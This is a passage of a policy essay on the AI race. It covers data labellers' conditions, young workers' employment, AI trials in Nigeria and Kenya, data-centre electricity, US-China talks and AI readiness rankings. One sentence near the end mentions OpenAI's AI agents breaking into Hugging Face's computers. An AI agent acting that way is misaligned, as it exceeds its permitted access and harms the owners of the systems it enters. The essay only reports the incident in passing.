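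There is some evidence that racing makes the work itself harder. One person who rated answers from Google's AI for a contractor told the Guardian in 2025 that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. xAI's changes are better documented. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the company used to tell several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had dropped that rule in a push for more users, and people training Grok's speech recognition were regularly working with sexually explicit conversations and sometimes with depictions of sexual violence. xAI asked staff to sign a waiver warning of content that might be "traumatising".

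Data work also gives people an income, and some of it pays well. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train models, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. As models improve, developers need less simple labelling and more expert advice. xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers in September 2025 and said it would hire many more specialists. Scaling may therefore raise the average pay of data workers while taking jobs from those with the fewest alternatives.

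### Young workers in exposed jobs

Far more people use AI at work than help to make it. The best-known evidence on how this affects their jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study updated in August. The three economists used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

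Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

The 19% gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners. Young people already in these jobs became less likely to leave them, whether by choice or not. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed at these companies fell by only 1.9%, and the study found no widespread job losses across the economy.

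Critics have suggested causes other than AI. Google economists pointed to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can do, and companies may be reluctant to hire beginners they have to train over video calls. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in the relevant respect, such as whether the work can be done from home. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell below growth in the least exposed fifth.

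| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains about 15% of it. Education explains much more, as about half of the gap disappeared when the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. With all three factors included, the remaining gap cannot be distinguished from zero, because the data are consistent with anything from a gap of 19 points to an advantage of 3.

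The education result has two possible explanations. If AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, it will affect graduate jobs most, and a comparison that controls for education will hide part of its effect. But employers may have cut back on young graduates for some other reason, in which case the cuts are being wrongly attributed to AI. The data can't show which explanation is right.

The best sign that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment is that the fall varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users in each occupation mostly have Claude do tasks for them or help them do the tasks. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the tasks, and there was no similar pattern where it mostly helps. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

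*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, says they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and exposed occupations were sometimes already on a different path before ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings support the basic pattern, but a start in 2022 is suspiciously early for an effect of generative AI, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year.

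Wu found in September 2026 that unemployment among graduates had not spiked. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop, or who stays at university for another degree, is not unemployed. Wu's finding is still evidence against the more alarming claim that AI has already put graduates out of work in large numbers.

### What AI does for the people who use it

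AI can make workers more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. In the version published in 2025, the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced agents gained the most.

AI helps beginners most, yet companies are hiring fewer of them. Both can be true because a company with a fixed amount of work needs fewer beginners if AI lets ten do the work of twelve. It will hire more only if cheaper service brings in enough new customers. So evidence that AI makes workers more productive doesn't show whether it will be good for their employment.

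The gains also vary a lot. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested that newer tools probably do save time, but METR couldn't tell how much because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI for comparison. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. In 2025 they reported average time savings of about 3% and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1%.

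None of these studies compares a world of racing developers with one of slower developers, so they can't show whether the race is to blame for the gap among young workers. A monopolist would also sell tools that replace beginners, and employers would buy them. Competition makes the tools cheaper and better sooner, which leaves students less time to choose another career. That doesn't prove the race is to blame, however, because employers are still learning to use the models they already have.

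### Who has AI and who uses it

The usual standard for development is the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. In 2020 Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues asked experts how AI might affect the goals' 169 targets, and concluded that it could help with 134 and hinder 59, with some targets in both groups. This finding is now mostly of historical interest, because the experts were judging the AI of their time and a count of targets gives tiny and huge effects the same weight.

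Poorer countries have very little of the hardware. The World Bank reported in 2025 that high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to other companies, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The Bank also estimated that about a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with around 5% in middle-income countries and less than 1% in low-income ones, where many people aren't online at all.

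Whether the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is growing depends on how one measures it. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the subject, estimated that the share of working-age people using AI rose during 2025 from 22.9% to 24.7% in richer countries and from 13.1% to 14.1% in poorer ones. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But use grew by about 8% in both groups, so people in richer countries were still about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in poorer countries.

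In December 2025 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) warned of a "next great divergence", in which AI reverses the long trend of poorer countries catching up. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) found in the same year that 100 companies, mostly in the United States and China, paid for 40% of the world's private research and development. These figures show who is in a position to gain from AI, but so far there is little direct evidence that AI has made incomes diverge.

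UNDP's *Silicon states* blames the race more directly, arguing that an "AI arms race" in which one country's gain is another's loss will leave developing countries further behind. But it also says that these countries first need investment in electricity, digital infrastructure and skills, which they lacked long before the race began. Uribe Terán quotes India's prime minister, who similarly named computing power, talent, data and money as what poorer regions lack most. The race may make chips and engineers more expensive for them, but slowing it wouldn't provide the electricity, digital infrastructure, data or money they also need.

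Competition has also given poorer countries access to a good free model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek competes with American companies partly by giving its models away, and Microsoft estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. A single dominant developer would have had much less reason to offer a good model for free.

### Trials in schools and clinics

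The best evidence of benefits for development comes from trials. In 2024 a World Bank team tested an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They attended twelve 90-minute sessions, guided by a teacher. The team compared students who had won a place by lottery with those who hadn't. The offer of a place raised English scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

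That is a large effect for six weeks. However, the students without a place got no extra lessons, so the result combines the effect of AI with that of 18 hours of additional teaching. A trial that gave both groups the same sessions, but only one of them AI, would show how much the AI contributed. The result does show that the programme as a whole worked, which may be enough for a school deciding whether to run it.

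The clearest evidence from clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits, some of them to clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when the clinician had the system. Later, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for better care is therefore stronger than the evidence for better health. Independent trials are important because OpenAI had an interest in the result.

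AI advice can also leave some people worse off. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, so a government that looked only at the average would miss both effects. The struggling owners seem to have used the adviser for harder problems, where its advice was less useful.

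The trials in Nigeria and Kenya both used models that were no longer the newest. Past scaling contributed something to the results, because it produced those models. But the schools and clinics next needed mainly working computers, an internet connection and staff who knew how to use the system. At Penda, clinicians made better use of the AI after managers encouraged and coached them.

### Electricity

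Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2025 the IEA projected that this would rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3% of the total. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store emails and stream films, but the IEA expects AI to cause most of the growth.

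The share is small worldwide and much larger near the data centres. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay for reserve generating capacity in the year 2025–26. This externality comes to about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

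xAI's data centre in Memphis shows how haste can weaken an environmental protection. The company built it in 122 days in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines without an air pollution permit, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed this, counted up to 35 turbines on the site. The county gave xAI a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The extra pollution fell on people living nearby, though nobody has established how much it affected their health. A developer without rivals would still have wanted cheap power, but it would have had less reason to start before it had a permit.

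Efficiency gains, however, reduce the energy needed for each request. Google said in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that this figure had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. Competition on price gives companies a reason to reduce energy use. But total consumption can keep rising, because people make more requests when answers become cheaper and developers use the spare capacity to train larger models.

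### What a slower race would change

A slower race could mean that developers increase their compute more slowly, or that they feel less pressure to release products early. Slower compute growth would help most with electricity. If data centres' electricity use took ten years instead of six to grow from 415 to 945 terawatt-hours, the yearly increase would fall from 88 to 53 terawatt-hours. Grid companies would have more time to build power lines, and developers would have less reason to run turbines without permits.

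Less pressure to release early might have prevented Grok's sexualised images, because xAI could have tested the feature before giving it to millions of people. Slower growth in compute probably wouldn't have prevented them, since older image models can also undress someone in a photo. The most direct remedy is to require the safeguards that other companies already used and to punish violations in weeks instead of months. Surveillance needs different remedies, such as courts that can stop a government from spying on people and limits on what companies may sell to that government.

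A slower race might give data labellers longer deadlines, but it might also mean less work. Their pay and exposure to traumatic material depend more on who is responsible for their working conditions than on the pace of the race. A law that made developers answerable for conditions at their contractors would help even if the race continued.

The case of young workers is less certain because we don't know how much of the gap AI has caused. Slower AI progress would give them more time to adapt if AI is the main cause, but would otherwise do little for them. A subsidy for companies that hire and train beginners would help in either case, including if remote work turned out to matter more than the Stanford figures suggest.

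Slowing the race would do least to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. It might set poorer ones back if developers stopped giving models away or cutting prices. To repeat the Nigerian programme in more schools, a government would need to pay for teachers, computers and reliable electricity, and it could start with existing models.

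## Which values are shared, and whether states can compete on them

All 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, so better schooling in Nigeria became an official aim of the United States and China. If rival governments want the same things, they could compete to achieve them instead of competing to build data centres. But in March 2025 an American diplomat told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the goals. Whether states can compete on shared values therefore depends on which values they still share and what competing on them would involve.

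### Three kinds of competition

People who say states should compete on values can mean competing under common rules, competing to achieve the same aims, or competing to spread each state's own values.

Common rules let rivals try to win while limiting how they do it, but they don't stop a race to the bottom if the competitors check themselves. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better data for development, compares such rules to those in athletics, which stop trainers from injecting runners with harmful drugs. Airbus and Boeing already compete under common rules, since neither can sell an airliner until regulators have approved it. Even so, Boeing hurried its 737 MAX to market to match a new Airbus model, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed both competitive pressure and the American regulator,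 which had left too much of the checking to Boeing.

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both worked to eradicate smallpox. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease, and it later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States provided money and experts. Both governments hoped to win friends in poor countries, but rivalry was only one motive, and most of the work was cooperative. Smallpox had been eradicated by 1980. It helped that anyone could count the cases and that neither side lost when the other succeeded. AI tutoring in poor countries' schools partly meets these conditions, but military AI doesn't.

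A state can compete to spread its own values without sharing any with its rivals. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, accuses China of exporting a model of how to govern along with its surveillance systems. He cites a 2019 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which counted 75 countries that used AI surveillance from any supplier. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, but Risse reports the figure as at least 75 countries with Chinese technology. Spreading one's own values can also strengthen protections, as when European rules spread through the California effect. But it doesn't give rivals a common aim, so it doesn't support the premise that they could gain by improving the same outcomes.

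Real policies can be hard to classify. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the *global South* (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). If American companies respond by offering the same countries better tools for their clinics, the two powers are competing to achieve a shared aim. If the partners also have to adopt Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say, China is spreading its own values.

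### What governments have agreed

Governments have endorsed many statements of principle on AI. The table shows the positions of the United States and China when each was adopted or opened for signature.

| Agreement | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Not a member at the time | Adopted | None |
| OECD principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Adopted | Outside, but endorsed a G20 version | None |
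| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Binds countries that ratify it |
| UN Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | None |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | None |

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the boldest text. Its members agreed that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The United States rejoined the agency in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, asks for transparent, safe and accountable AI that respects human rights and democratic values. China endorsed the same phrase about democratic values in 2019, when the G20 group of large economies adopted much of the OECD's text.

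In the Global Digital Compact, UN members promised to apply human rights online, help poorer countries catch up, and set up a scientific panel and regular talks on AI. Only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties. Countries that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and give people a way to seek a remedy. But each country can decide how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply the convention to national security.

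The two summits are the best evidence of how much governments will accept. In Paris, 58 countries and organisations signed, but the United States and Britain declined. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 signed in New Delhi a year later, including both of them. Neither text was binding, so legal force can't explain why the United States refused the first. But India had moved the emphasis from risk and regulation to what keeps poorer countries from using AI at all, such as the cost of computing power and a lack of trained workers.

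The US government signed the declaration but still opposed international rules. Its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of the declaration and that the declaration wouldn't protect the public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it mattered that governments had made any commitments, and wanted them to make those commitments binding.

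Kak's reading fits the text. On jobs, the signatories mostly endorsed retraining, and on safety they recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. They also promised to build a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty" (quoted in Millennium Post, *AI for All*, 2026), a phrase that lets each government keep interpreting the principles for itself. Still, the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine all signed, which shows that even governments hostile to each other will endorse wider access, better skills and lower energy use. These are mostly development aims. Rights and working conditions are harder to agree on, because improving them usually requires a government or company to give something up.

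### Privacy in three places

If a woman tells a chatbot that she is depressed, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects her from arbitrary interference with her privacy. All the principles above are at least compatible with that protection, but how her words are handled depends on where she lives.

The European Union gives health information special protection. The company would normally need the woman's explicit consent to use it, and an independent authority could investigate and fine the company. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also treats health information as sensitive and requires separate consent. Risse says that this law resembles Europe's on paper, but that it protects people from companies much more than from the government, which can access the data without meaningful independent oversight. The United States has no comprehensive federal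 privacy law. A federal law protects what the woman tells her doctor, but generally not what she types into an ordinary chatbot, so her protection there depends largely on her state's laws and the company's promises.

All three governments could therefore sign a statement that AI must respect privacy without changing anything. This can happen even when the wording is specific, as in the UNESCO text. China accepted the passage against mass surveillance, yet Risse describes cameras, DNA collection and compulsory phone software that the authorities have used to monitor and detain Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. China denies abusing Uyghurs and says its policy is meant to fight terrorism.

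The United States and China have each ratified only one of the two human rights covenants, and not the same one, so Risse isn't quite right that all three powers have ratified the human rights framework. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China has ratified the second but not the first, which it signed in 1998. The EU itself belongs to neither, though all its member states belong to both.

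### Why no power does all of it

Risse explains these differences with three conditions that he thinks a government must meet before its AI rules can serve human rights. It needs *governance reach*, the practical ability to enforce rules on the main developers and users of AI. It needs *technological power*, meaning that much of the leading development and computing happens under its control. And it needs *rights commitment*, a dedication to human rights that limits both the state and the market.

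Risse argues that each of the three powers meets at most two of the conditions. China has reach and considerable technology but lacks the commitment, so effective government makes repression more efficient. The United States has the technology but governs it weakly. The EU has the strongest commitment but builds few leading models. Risse calls this a trilemma, though he concedes that a government could in principle meet all three conditions. He has also written at length about American failures on human rights, and notes that critics object to the uses of AI that European law still allows in policing and migration control.

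The EU can already fine American developers that want European customers, so the condition about technology seems the least necessary. Risse answers that such fines work best when regulators can see what they are regulating. European officials can examine a chatbot's answers more easily than the choices its developer made in training, and those choices may matter more.

If Risse is broadly right, a call to compete on values won't settle much by itself, because each power could accept it in good faith and propose the contest it expects to win. The Americans might choose useful inventions, the Europeans legal rights and the Chinese cheap access.

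### The slogans and the case for each

The Trump administration's stated aim is to win the AI race. The best argument for this aim is about security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Another argument is about values. If one country's companies will set the defaults for systems used everywhere, many people would prefer that country to have independent courts and a free press.

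The United States also competes as part of a group. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with India and eight other countries on protecting the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) sets the declaration in the context of competition with China. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data doubts that shutting rivals out works. DeepSeek's executives said that American restrictions on chips had pushed them to get more from less computing power. DeepSeek has an interest in saying so, but Bessent himself says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they may still buy because China is building its own, though he thinks China is many years behind. Winning would not necessarily leave Americans better off, either.

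European officials present trustworthy AI as a selling point, and the European Commission argued in 2019 that an ethical approach could give European companies a competitive advantage. The argument makes sense for customers such as hospitals and banks, which lose a great deal when a system fails and may pay more for one that an independent body has checked. The approach has worked less well for general-purpose chatbots, where the leading products are American or Chinese. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that the EU's rules were holding back its technology companies, while others complain that the rules are too weak. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, so European sellers can't yet point to compliance as proof of quality.

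China's slogan is "AI for All". In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, an Indian editor defends it by arguing that China put rules before scale. Since 2023, China has required chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment, and by April 2026 developers had registered 868 services. Companies must also label AI-generated content. Chinese developers give away strong models that anyone can run on their own machines. In early tests, one of these came close to the best closed systems at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

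The free models are a real benefit, as DeepSeek's popularity in Africa suggests. The rules are harder to judge, because the editor lists checking users' identities among the protections, but a dissident might see it as a threat. The same regulations require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a security assessment can protect both the public from fraud and the Communist Party from criticism. The slogan "AI for All" isn't distinctively Chinese either, since India, which signed the American-led declaration on supply chains, also used it for the New Delhi summit.

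India's version starts from practical obstacles, and the declaration's voluntary charter on access to AI resources reflects this. The charter doesn't fund any computers, but India can ask for better terms by dealing with both sides, because each wants it as a partner.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, raise a different worry on behalf of Africa and the rest of the global South. When the great powers export their AI systems and the accompanying laws, people elsewhere have to live with categories they had no part in making. Gwagwa and Mollema call this *cultural imposition* and compare it to colonial practice. They also worry about *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people can't get a harm recognised because the accepted concepts don't cover it. For example, a developer might record an endangered language to train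 a model. Under a law based on individual consent, the developer would need permission from each speaker, but the community may feel that the language belongs to all of them. Someone who starts from Ubuntu, an African tradition that understands a person through relationships with others, would see the problem more readily.

Gwagwa and Mollema propose that governments first agree on which benefits and harms matter, taking the global South's experience into account, and then on common procedures and essential standards. The risk is that rulers will speak for their culture and use it as an excuse. For example, a president who wants to read people's messages can say that privacy is a Western idea. Gwagwa and Mollema guard against this by tying their proposal to international human rights norms and by saying that Western values aren't wrong in themselves. This doesn't settle the hard cases, but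 it means that a country's silence during the drafting shouldn't count as agreement.

### Whether talk of a race makes it worse

Most of these slogans assume that a race is under way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Officials who believe they are racing have less patience for a slow public discussion of what AI is for, and more reason to cut corners. If each side hears the other talk about winning, they may start a race that neither had planned. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that American claims about such a race could make it real.

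The "missile gap" is a precedent. American politicians claimed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. By the end of 1961, American intelligence had established that the Soviets had only a few. Kennedy's government still planned for about 1,000 new missiles, and the Soviet Union later built enough to catch up. Both countries also had many reasons to arm besides the false claim.

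Experiments give more direct evidence that words affect behaviour. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round when the researchers called it the "Community Game", and about a third did when they called it the "Wall Street Game", though the payoffs were identical. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second could see the first's choice. The name seems to change what people expect from each other more than what they want. If governments are similar, which is a large assumption, talk of a race should do the most damage where they can't see what the other side is building.

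The usual reply is that the rivalry would be just as real whatever American politicians called it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese commentators also talk about a race, and Asia Times reports their claim that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes AI will let it make decisions faster than its enemies (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

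The reply succeeds for chips and weapons, where each side does try to keep the other behind. It is much weaker as a defence of everything that politicians justify by the race. For example, the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House passed in 2025 would have covered many laws on matters such as hiring. Those laws have almost no effect on how fast OpenAI can train a model, so the rivalry doesn't justify blocking them.

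### Who decides the pace

Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI would leave much of the decision to company executives and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, ask why the public shouldn't make it. They describe a race between companies inside a race between governments. The race between governments gives companies their best excuse for not slowing down, which is that China will win if they do.

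Landemore and Tang compare both races to a *stag hunt* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. In the numbers below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A does best by pacing too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B races, A does best by racing. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should pace when *p* is above two-thirds. The rivals can therefore both pace without a world government forcing them to, as long as they have good reason to trust each other.

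That hopeful conclusion depends on how much a lead is worth. If the payoff for racing while the other side paces were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and A would race even if it were certain that B would pace. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth little because the race might ruin everyone, including the winner. Bessent considers a lead America's best defence. As long as officials in Washington or Beijing agree with him, assurance that the other side will pace won't be enough to stop them from racing.

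Landemore and Tang argue that rivals who want to pace themselves need a way to check what others are doing and a witness that all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could help with the checking. But the companies hire them and set the risk levels they judge by, so a rival company has little reason to trust them and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of companies and states.

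Such assemblies have worked within countries. In 2017, 99 Irish citizens chosen to reflect the population recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed the following year. But the Irish parliament had asked for their advice and could call the referendum. A world assembly would have no parliament to act on its recommendations. When 100 people from around the world advised the UN climate conference of 2021, governments were free to ignore them.

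A world assembly's makeup would also cause trouble. If organisers drew 1,000 members at random from the whole population, about 170 would be Chinese and 40 American. That is fair to individuals, but it is hard to imagine the US government accepting the result, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. Unlike such an assembly, Congress could make a pause binding on American companies, as Representative Yassamin Ansari wants, but people in Kenya or Bangladesh have no vote there. An assembly might still be useful as an adviser because, unlike polls, it could show what people want after they have heard the evidence.

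### The US-China dialogue

The trust that a stag hunt requires would have to begin with the two leading powers, and they have started to talk. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

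Bessent expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary omitted those subjects. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation against AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump told the same gathering of leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. China's account of the two leaders' meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

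The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. If so, this goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA found no written statement that includes the new promise, and China's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The report also raises the question of what would count as human involvement, since an officer could approve every strike, or approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to the machine.

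Meanwhile the competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 December that the United States wasn't trying to strangle China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

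By early December the two powers had the beginnings of a common rule, covering only dangers that threaten them both. The agenda Bessent described didn't include privacy, working conditions or access for poorer countries. The governments have agreed only in principle to explore the alert channel, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they haven't said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning or how the other side should respond. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might treat it as an attack even if Washington considered it an accident to report.

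## How to keep score without rewarding appearances

Rivals can compete on rights, work and development only if they know which outcomes count and who measures them. The fourth premise of the argument against racing, that competitors could gain by improving outcomes, therefore depends on a score they care about and can't easily fake.

Governments care about rankings. The London consultancy Oxford Insights ranked countries' AI readiness in December 2025. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated reaching 40th place in *+14 spots in a year* (2025). Cairo Governorate announced in *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* that Egypt came 51st overall but shared first place for "Policy Capacity", with a perfect score of 100.

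Some of the December scores were wrong. In the corrected version by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), published a month later, Ukraine is 41st and Egypt 52nd. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) had reported Vietnam as 57th, and the correction raised it to 45th without any change in its policies.

### What capacity rankings count

Most of the well-known rankings compare countries' capacity to build or use AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) updates Stanford University's ranking with data up to 2024, combining measures such as research, patents, investment and talent for 36 countries. The United States came first with 78.60 points, ahead of China with 36.95 and India with 21.59, according to Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*. The 2024 Global AI Index,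 from the British news company Tortoise Media, ranked 83 countries on 122 indicators and put the United States, China and Singapore at the top. Both rankings mostly measure inputs and outputs.

Oxford Insights takes a more promising approach by assessing how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Its 2025 index covers 195 countries and groups 69 indicators into six pillars. The United States, France and Britain rank highest. But the index measures whether a government is in a position to help people much more than whether it has helped them.

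The governance pillar covers the principles and structures a government uses to protect people's rights as AI spreads. China scores 91 on it and Saudi Arabia 93, while Canada scores 77 and New Zealand 72. Few people would think a Uyghur in Xinjiang is safer from AI surveillance than a New Zealander. The most likely explanation is that the pillar scores written rules, whether or not they restrain the government that wrote them.

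Chatham House found other weaknesses in its 2023 review of these rankings. Seven of the ten indicators that Oxford Insights then used came straight from other indexes. Some rankings counted a large search engine and a city council with a decades-old algorithm as one AI service each. Stanford and Tortoise also relied on LinkedIn profiles, where people describe their own AI skills and some exaggerate. LinkedIn is less popular in some regions than in others, and citation counts can under-represent researchers in the global South, so both measures may make poorer countries look weaker than they are.

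Oxford Insights has since replaced its ten indicators, which deals with part of this criticism, but the change can't fix the shortage of data by itself. Iida and colleagues think China's position probably understates its abilities, because outsiders can't see much of what its government and companies do.

### Rankings of conduct

Some newer rankings assess how governments and companies behave. A South African research centre's Global Index on Responsible AI compared 135 countries in its second edition in July 2026. It found that national strategies, laws and international commitments are multiplying faster than the means to enforce them, as Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports.

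Nigeria came 38th in this index and first in Africa, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*. Oxford Insights put it 70th, behind South Africa, Mauritius and Kenya. The two indexes measure different things, so they can both be right. But Nigeria's recognition rests partly on its national strategy's promises about AI literacy rather than on outcomes. The top finding of the index's own first edition, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), was that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI".

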